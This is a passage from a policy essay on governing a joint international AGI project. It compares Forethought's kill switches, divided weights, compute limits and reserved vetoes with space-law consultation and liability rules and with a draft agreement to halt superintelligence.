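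Neither list of reserved decisions includes the start of a training run. The draft treaty does require a responsible scaling policy, which sets out the safeguards developers need before they build more capable models. The policy needs two-thirds of the votes to pass. A government that feared an accident during training or testing would have to rely on that policy, since its say over deployment would come too late.

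The kill switches could let a single founder block the project again. Forethought does not specify whether one founder could use them without the others. If it could, each of the nine would have a veto over the whole project, including its routine work, and a government in a trade dispute could threaten to use it. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* acknowledges that the United States might not accept shared switches, and suggests that each founder could own part of the chips and be able to destroy its own. A founder with 5% of the chips could then remove 5% of the computing power, but would lose its own chips by doing so. It would therefore have less reason to bluff and less power to stop the project.

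A founder that left would take one piece of each encrypted model, and that piece is useless by itself. If it did not train frontier models of its own, it could keep some benefits as a country in good standing, including a share of the profits and access to the project's AI. If it did train them, the members would shut it out of AI trade. These terms should deter a small country much more than the United States, which would have the largest share of the equity and half of the computing power on its territory. The kill switches and divided weights are meant largely to stop the Americans from taking over the data centres once they had AGI.

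Forethought presents all of this as work in progress. The author has since become less sure that an international project is desirable at all, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend.

### Consultation and liability

Space law offers a way to protect outsiders without giving them a veto. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty, reprinted in UNOOSA's *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space* (2008), requires a state to consult others before any activity that it has reason to believe could interfere harmfully with their work in space. A state that fears such interference can also request consultation.

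Consultation does not have to end in agreement, so nobody can hold up a project by refusing to settle, but for the same reason it may give outsiders little protection. The duty to consult also covers only interference with activities in space, not danger to people on the ground. For an AI project, the members could extend it to any serious risk abroad, and require the sponsors to share a summary of their safety tests and wait a fixed period before going ahead.

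The Liability Convention, in force since 1972, covers compensation after space accidents. A state that launches an object is "absolutely liable" for damage it causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. If one satellite hits another, the launching state is liable only if it was at fault. The same distinction would suit a joint AI venture. Participants could settle losses among themselves according to fault, but compensate outsiders regardless of fault.

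Under full liability, the three participants in the earlier example must compensate the other seventeen states for any harm. If the expected harm is 20 to each state, the participants expect to pay 340, more than the 240 they expect to gain, so they drop the project. If the expected harm is 5, they expect to pay 85 out of a gain of 285, so they go ahead. Liability leads them to the right choice for the world in both cases, without giving outsiders a vote they could sell.

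This works only if the participants can pay. Suppose the expected harm of 20 to each outsider is a 1% chance of losing 2,000. An accident would then cost the seventeen outsiders 34,000. If the three participants could pay only 10,000, their expected bill would be 100 instead of 340, and they would go ahead with the harmful project. Compulsory insurance or a deposit paid in advance would help with moderate accidents, but nobody can insure against a catastrophe that destroys the insurers too.

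Collecting the money can also be hard. If diplomacy does not settle a claim within a year, either side can demand a three-member commission, with each side choosing one member and both choosing the chair. But the commission's award is only a recommendation unless both sides have agreed to be bound by it. After the satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union and Canada settled in 1981 for 3 million Canadian dollars, about half of what Canada had claimed.

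An AI accident might be harder to trace than a satellite, just as the break-in at Hugging Face was hard to trace at first. The Liability Convention also covers only death, injury and damage to property, so under a treaty with similar wording, a state would have no claim if its industries suffered because a neighbour had a better model.

A member that stays out of an optional programme may still be liable for damage the programme causes. ESA has formally accepted the Liability Convention, under which an organisation and its members that are parties to the Convention are jointly liable. If the organisation does not pay within six months, the victim can claim the whole sum from any of those members. The Convention makes no exception for a member that declined to join the programme. In 1977 ESA's Council adopted a resolution, reproduced in UNOOSA's *Bilateral and Multilateral Agreements Governing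 Space Activities*, on how to divide the cost between the agency, its members and the states participating in a programme. The founders of an AI venture should agree on how to divide such costs before the first training run, because states that do not fund a project will not expect to pay for its accidents.

A state can leave either space treaty with a year's notice. A joint AI venture could hold a government liable for its share of the damage caused by a model it helped train, even after that government left. ESA already has a similar rule for contracts, which a departing state must help pay off.

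### Limits on projects outside the venture

A government that loses a vote may build the project at home, and the other mechanisms can do little to stop it. Forethought therefore proposes that members agree not to train frontier models outside the joint project. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP (floating-point operations, the calculations a computer performs in training). To train a model above that limit, a developer would need the project's approval and would have to accept checks that the model could not automate much of AI research. This is meant to give the joint project at least a temporary monopoly, so that it could slow down at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking it.

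The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation, would give a joint international laboratory a similar monopoly on building very high-risk AI. It would also ban anyone from building AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safeguards existed.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a halt instead of a monopoly in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it soon. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, with approved exceptions for uses such as medical technology. Runs between 10²² and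 10²⁴ FLOP would need inspectors' approval.

Forethought's limit is a thousand times higher than the one in the draft agreement. If the chips promised to EFAI were as fast as Nvidia's H100 and ran at full speed all year, they would perform about 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations. EFAI could use all of those operations on one model and stay below Forethought's limit, but that would be more than 300 times what the draft agreement allows.

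Either limit would weaken with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better training methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After three years, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore match a run 27 times larger today. Their agreement would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, a restriction they regard as regrettable but necessary.

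The draft agreement gives vetoes to the United States and China, the two countries whose participation it most needs. They would initially make up an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and either could veto decisions of the technical body that applies the rules. Other countries could join the Council later, but those outside it would have no vote, and amendments would take effect without their consent. Forethought gives most of its project's founders no individual veto because the project has to build something, whereas a body that exists to keep a ban in place can tolerate vetoes better.

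The draft is also stricter than Forethought's about leaving. A departing state must give twelve months' notice and, in that time, give up or disable its advanced chipmaking equipment and any computing clusters above the equivalent of 16 H100 chips. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining parties could respond with sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes. This is the only one of the devices that tries to stop a state from leaving to do what the others had forbidden. Governments might refuse to join on those terms, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

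### Would reserved decisions bring gridlock back?

The main objection to reserving decisions is that worried governments will keep adding to the list until little can happen without their consent. The fusion project ITER weights votes by contribution, but Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) notes that its members must still agree unanimously on the budget, the director general, changes to cost sharing, new members and amendments, among other things. An AI venture with a list that long would have much the same problems as ELDO and ESRO.

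*The International AGI Project Series* (Forethought, 2026) proposes that countries other than the United States have real influence over a small number of reserved decisions, while the Americans run the project from day to day. A defender of reserved decisions can add that the damage from a deadlock depends on what happens in the meantime. If members cannot agree to release a model, it stays in the laboratory and they can release it later, whereas they cannot take back weights that thousands of people have already copied.

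However, a veto does not always favour caution. The table applies this test to decisions from both proposals.

| Decision | Who can block it | What happens if they do |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model's weights (Forethought) | The United States, or any four founders | The weights stay secret |
| A training run between the two limits (Scher and colleagues) | The United States or China | The run does not start |
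| Keeping an emergency limit beyond 30 days (Scher and colleagues) | The United States or China | The old, looser limit returns |
| Inspecting a suspected site (Scher and colleagues) | The United States or China | No inspection takes place |
| Acting against a member that breaks the rules (Forethought) | The United States, or any four founders | The member may go unpunished |

Blocking either of the first two decisions keeps a risk from growing, while blocking any of the last three may leave a danger in place. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body can tighten a limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Either country could therefore restore the old limit by withholding approval. It could also block an inspection of its own data centres, though the other country could still use its intelligence services. The draft would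 be safer if a tighter limit stayed in force until the Council agreed to lift it, and if a country had no vote on inspections of its own sites.

The same test suggests keeping the venture's budget off the list, because a government that could block the budget could stop testers' salaries and security fixes along with the next training run.

Even a veto that can only stop things has drawbacks. If a medical model arrives a year late, people may die whom it could have saved. If American and Chinese companies carry on, a pause in a European venture might reduce its influence without making anyone much safer. The case for such a veto is therefore strongest when a decision cannot be reversed and rivals are not about to take the same step.

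The founders could also limit how long a state can block a decision. For some decisions, Intelsat's early rules reduced the support needed from other members after 60 days. In a joint AI venture, any member might be able to suspend a release for 30 days while the testers investigated its concern. After that, it would need five other members to keep the release on hold. The suspensions would have to run at the same time. Otherwise, seventeen worried governments could use theirs in turn and delay a model by 510 days without persuading any other member.

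### States that never join

None of these mechanisms binds a state that never joined the venture. A venture of European governments cannot stop a laboratory in California or Beijing from training a model. Space law has the same limit, since its treaties require consultation and compensation only between states that have accepted them.

Forethought would encourage non-members to cooperate by offering them profits, access to AI and a promise not to use it against their sovereignty. Scher and colleagues would deny non-members advanced chips and, in an emergency, authorise force against them. They appeal to the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter. Lawyers would certainly dispute whether that right covers attacking a data centre because of what it might produce, and a nuclear-armed state could ignore the threat more easily than others.

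The venture can still make binding commitments to non-members, such as compensating any country that its models harm, warning neighbours before a dangerous test, and hearing their objections before a release. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* recommends giving the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. These commitments would protect outsiders only from the venture's own projects.
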